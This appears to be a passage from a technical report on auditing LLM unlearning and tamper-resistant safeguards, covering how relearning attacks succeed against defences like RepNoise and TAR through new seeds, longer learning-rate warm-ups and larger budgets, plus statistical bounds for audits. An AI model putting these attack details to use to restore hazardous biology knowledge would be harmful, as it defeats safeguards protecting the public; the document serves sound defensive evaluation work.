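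The result of a relearning run can depend on the fine-tuning text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited small parts of a model to suppress a memorised secret, and counted the secret as recovered when the model gave it a probability above 90%. Training on the secret itself recovered it within one to three steps, whichever part had been edited. The probability never passed 0.26% in 50 steps of training on background text from the same domain. An auditor who used only background text would have recorded a failed recovery, although a probe of the edited model's activations still detected the secret perfectly.

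Training a model on unlearned facts can teach it those facts again, so an auditor needs to test it on facts left out of the training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a test that Deeb and Roger proposed in 2024. After unlearning the whole forget set, the tester fine-tunes the model on 80% of it and measures accuracy on the other 20%. If the two parts share no facts, a large rise in accuracy on the 20% is evidence that the model had kept the knowledge.

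### Failures that new seeds overturned

Two defences from 2024, RepNoise and TAR, appeared to withstand fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble noise. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to resist them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated each of the developers' attacks five times with new seeds in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

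The original RepNoise code did not shuffle the fine-tuning data, so all repeats of an attack were identical and together counted as one attempt. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and changed nothing else. At two of the learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

Researchers repeated three attacks on a TAR model whose accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was about 25%. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best of five for each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

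The developers' figures fell within the range of the new results, so their reported failures were probably genuine. But an attack that usually works can still fail on a single run.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found a software fault that had made their tests too easy. The data loader ignored their chosen seeds and used a default, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders already used to train the defence. An auditor should check that runs with different seeds actually differ.

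*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, reported that the defence was highly sensitive to the seed. At a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁵, it held for three epochs with seed 17 but failed after one epoch with seed 7. The main results used only seed 42.

The seed can also reverse a comparison between defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) fine-tuned models protected by RepNoise and by a newer defence, BECON, for 20 epochs with three seeds. RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, and BECON's were 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6 (lower is better). RepNoise did better only with the first seed, the one used for the paper's main results.

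The results of other attacks vary less between random seeds. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) fine-tuned six language models on model-generated text and recovered more hidden private information than before fine-tuning with all three seeds for every model.

### Failures that a change of settings overturned

Small changes to the attack's training settings also broke TAR. One of the developers' attacks raised the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps and then kept it constant. Its results varied widely between random seeds, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues extended the increase to 100 steps and then lowered the rate, and the attack succeeded consistently. With this schedule, even training on general biology text largely restored the model's accuracy.

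They also found a likely explanation. At the start of fine-tuning, TAR makes the gradients (the values the optimiser uses to change the weights) extremely large. The resulting updates probably damage the model before it can recover anything. A slower start avoids this damage.

A failed run may therefore mean only that the fine-tuning ruined the model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, general accuracy is low too. They consider preserving general accuracy the attacker's responsibility. For an auditor, though, a ruined copy is a sign that the fine-tuning recipe needs adjusting, and even ten such copies are poor evidence that the model resists relearning.

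### Dependence on the budget

Let T be the number of fine-tuning steps needed to recover the knowledge with a given seed. With a budget of b steps, the success rate is the probability that T is at most b. Suppose T is between 800 and 1,200 for every seed. After ten failed runs of 500 steps, the auditor can correctly report an upper limit of 26% on the success rate at that budget, but an attacker who trains for 1,500 steps will always succeed. Running more seeds at 500 steps would lower the limit without showing that longer runs succeed.

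The results for TAR come close to this pattern. After correcting the seed fault, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with different data orders. The model's prediction error on the hazardous text stayed high in all five runs for the first 500 steps. The runs then diverged, so five failures at 500 steps would have been weak evidence about the outcome at 1,000.

One long run can test several budgets if the auditor checks the model along the way. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, for example, measures recovery after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. A run that has recovered nothing at any checkpoint up to 1,000 steps is also a failed 500-step run, provided the learning rate doesn't depend on the planned length. If the rate falls to zero by the end of each run, the first 500 steps of a 1,000-step run are a different attack from a 500-step run.

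An attack's budget includes its optimiser, learning rate and data as well as its number of steps, and *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied all four. One epoch with SGD, the simplest common optimiser, recovered nothing from any model. Ten epochs with AdamW, which is more widely used, raised the recovery score to 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP, a newer unlearning method, where 1 is complete recovery. The training data included the forget set, so some of this recovery may be new learning. Even so, an auditor who ran one epoch of SGD with ten different seeds would report ten failures for the RMU model, with the same 26% upper limit as for any other ten failures.

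Some researchers avoid absolute claims for this reason. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacks every model in the same way, by training it for five epochs on 50 documents from the forget set. It states that a stronger attack would recover more from all of the models, and claims only to rank them at this attack strength. Qi and colleagues point to safe certification as another approach to follow. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

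### Models that survived long fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning hazardous biology by removing documents about dual-use biology from the training data. They flagged documents with a list of keywords and, in one version, used a second program to review some of them. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models show how a model that never learned most of the material responds to relearning attacks, although filtering training data is not unlearning.

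The attacks fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout and outperformed models with defences added after training. This was a severe test because the fine-tuning text included papers that the WMDP questions were based on, so the attack could teach the answers as well as revive them.

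Fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia articles could revive hidden knowledge while teaching little of the tested biology. It did not change the filtered models' accuracy, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a defence that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. This is good evidence that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge, while the circuit-breaking models still had some.

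The number of runs adds little to this evidence. Each model went through four runs. Two changed all the weights, and two used LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. Even if all four count as failures from one attack distribution, the upper limit on the success rate is 53%. For either method alone, it is 78%.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model and then put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. None of the defences withstood this combined attack. The result matters to a developer who wants to prevent the model from helping with dangerous work, but it doesn't show that the model had kept the knowledge, since the prompt supplied it.

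### Wilks's tolerance bound

Recording a run only as a success or failure discards much of its information. Suppose the original model scores 64%, guessing scores 25%, and the auditor counts a run as a success if accuracy reaches 60%. Ten runs that all end at 26% and ten that all end at 58% both count as ten failures and give the same upper bound, although the model in the second set recovered most of what it had lost.

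The auditor could instead record the highest accuracy each run reaches. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* does this because accuracy in some runs peaks before the end. It first averages accuracy over several neighbouring epochs so that a brief random peak doesn't decide the result. It also measures accuracy by the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which can reveal partial recovery before the model chooses that option.

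In 1941, the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to obtain a limit from the highest of such scores. Let q be the 95th percentile, the score that only the top 5% of runs exceed. One run has at most a 95% chance of scoring below q, so the chance that n independent runs all do so is at most

0.95ⁿ.

Let q be the 95th percentile of scores across all runs of the same recipe. The probability that 59 independent runs all score below q is at most 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So with at least 95% confidence, the highest of the 59 scores is at or above q, and at least 95% of all such runs would score no higher. For example, if the highest accuracy is 31%, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such runs would reach no more than 31%.

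The method needs 59 runs for the same reason that the zero-success bound needs 59 failures to exclude a rate of 5%. Here, though, the auditor doesn't have to choose a success threshold beforehand, because the highest score takes its place. The scores can have any distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, the runs only need to be exchangeable, provided the sequence could continue indefinitely.

With fewer runs, the highest score covers a smaller share of possible runs. At 95% confidence, it covers at least 55% after five runs, 74% after 10 and 86% after 20. An auditor who distrusts the highest score, perhaps because of a fault in the judge, can use the second highest instead, but then needs 93 runs to cover 95% of possible runs.

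The highest score so far is a better guide to the next run than to all future runs. Any of 11 exchangeable runs is equally likely to score highest, so after 10 runs the next has at most a 1 in 11 chance of setting a new record. But an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best copy. Over 14 runs, the attacker has about an even chance of getting at least one result in the top 5%, and Wilks's bound does not limit how high such a result could be.

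### A few strong runs or many weak ones

An auditor with only a few long, varied runs may argue that they are more informative than many short ones. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models underwent four attacks totaling about 40,000 steps. That would have been enough for 80 runs of 500 steps, and if all 80 had failed, the upper limit would have fallen from 53% to 3.7%. But those runs would not have tested what happens after 500 steps, where TAR's resistance became unreliable, so the long runs were the better choice despite their much higher upper limit.

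The formula cannot justify this choice, because it gives every failed run the same weight. An auditor can weight the runs by likelihood ratios, as Kaur does, but then has to judge how likely each attack is to succeed against a model that still holds the knowledge. Suppose a strong attack restores the knowledge in 90% of such models and a weak one in 5%, while neither ever succeeds on a model without it. One failure of the strong attack then divides the odds that the model holds the knowledge by ten. The same reduction would take 45 independent failures of weak attacks.

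This reasoning also supports using different kinds of attack. If a model resists the strong recipe because of some property of its weights, it will probably resist with a new seed too. A strong attack of a different kind therefore adds more evidence than a second run of the same recipe, which adds little.

The 90% is hard to know, because an estimate from other models may not carry over to the model under test. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, used 26 attacks that varied in optimiser, data, learning rate and length. On average, these raised an RMU model's biology accuracy from 31.2% to 64.9%, so they were strong by that standard. Against TAR, average accuracy reached only 35.2%. Yet the attack that Qi and colleagues made reliable against TAR differed from one of Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks only in its learning-rate schedule.

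One of the 26 attacks, run in two versions, trained the model first on harmless text and then on hazardous biology. Against an earlier form of TAR, the two versions raised accuracy to 58.7% on average. After TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, included a short version of this attack in TAR's training, the average fell to 29.7%. An auditor should therefore keep some attacks secret from the developer.

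As with prompts, the 26% limit applies to ten different recipes only if the auditor draws them at random from a list of optimisers, learning rates, datasets and lengths. It then limits the average success rate across the list, which depends on how many poor recipes the list contains. If nine recipes in ten can never recover anything and the tenth always works, ten random draws will all fail 35% of the time. The 26% limit would be correct for the list as a whole, but an attacker who knew which recipe worked would succeed on the first run.
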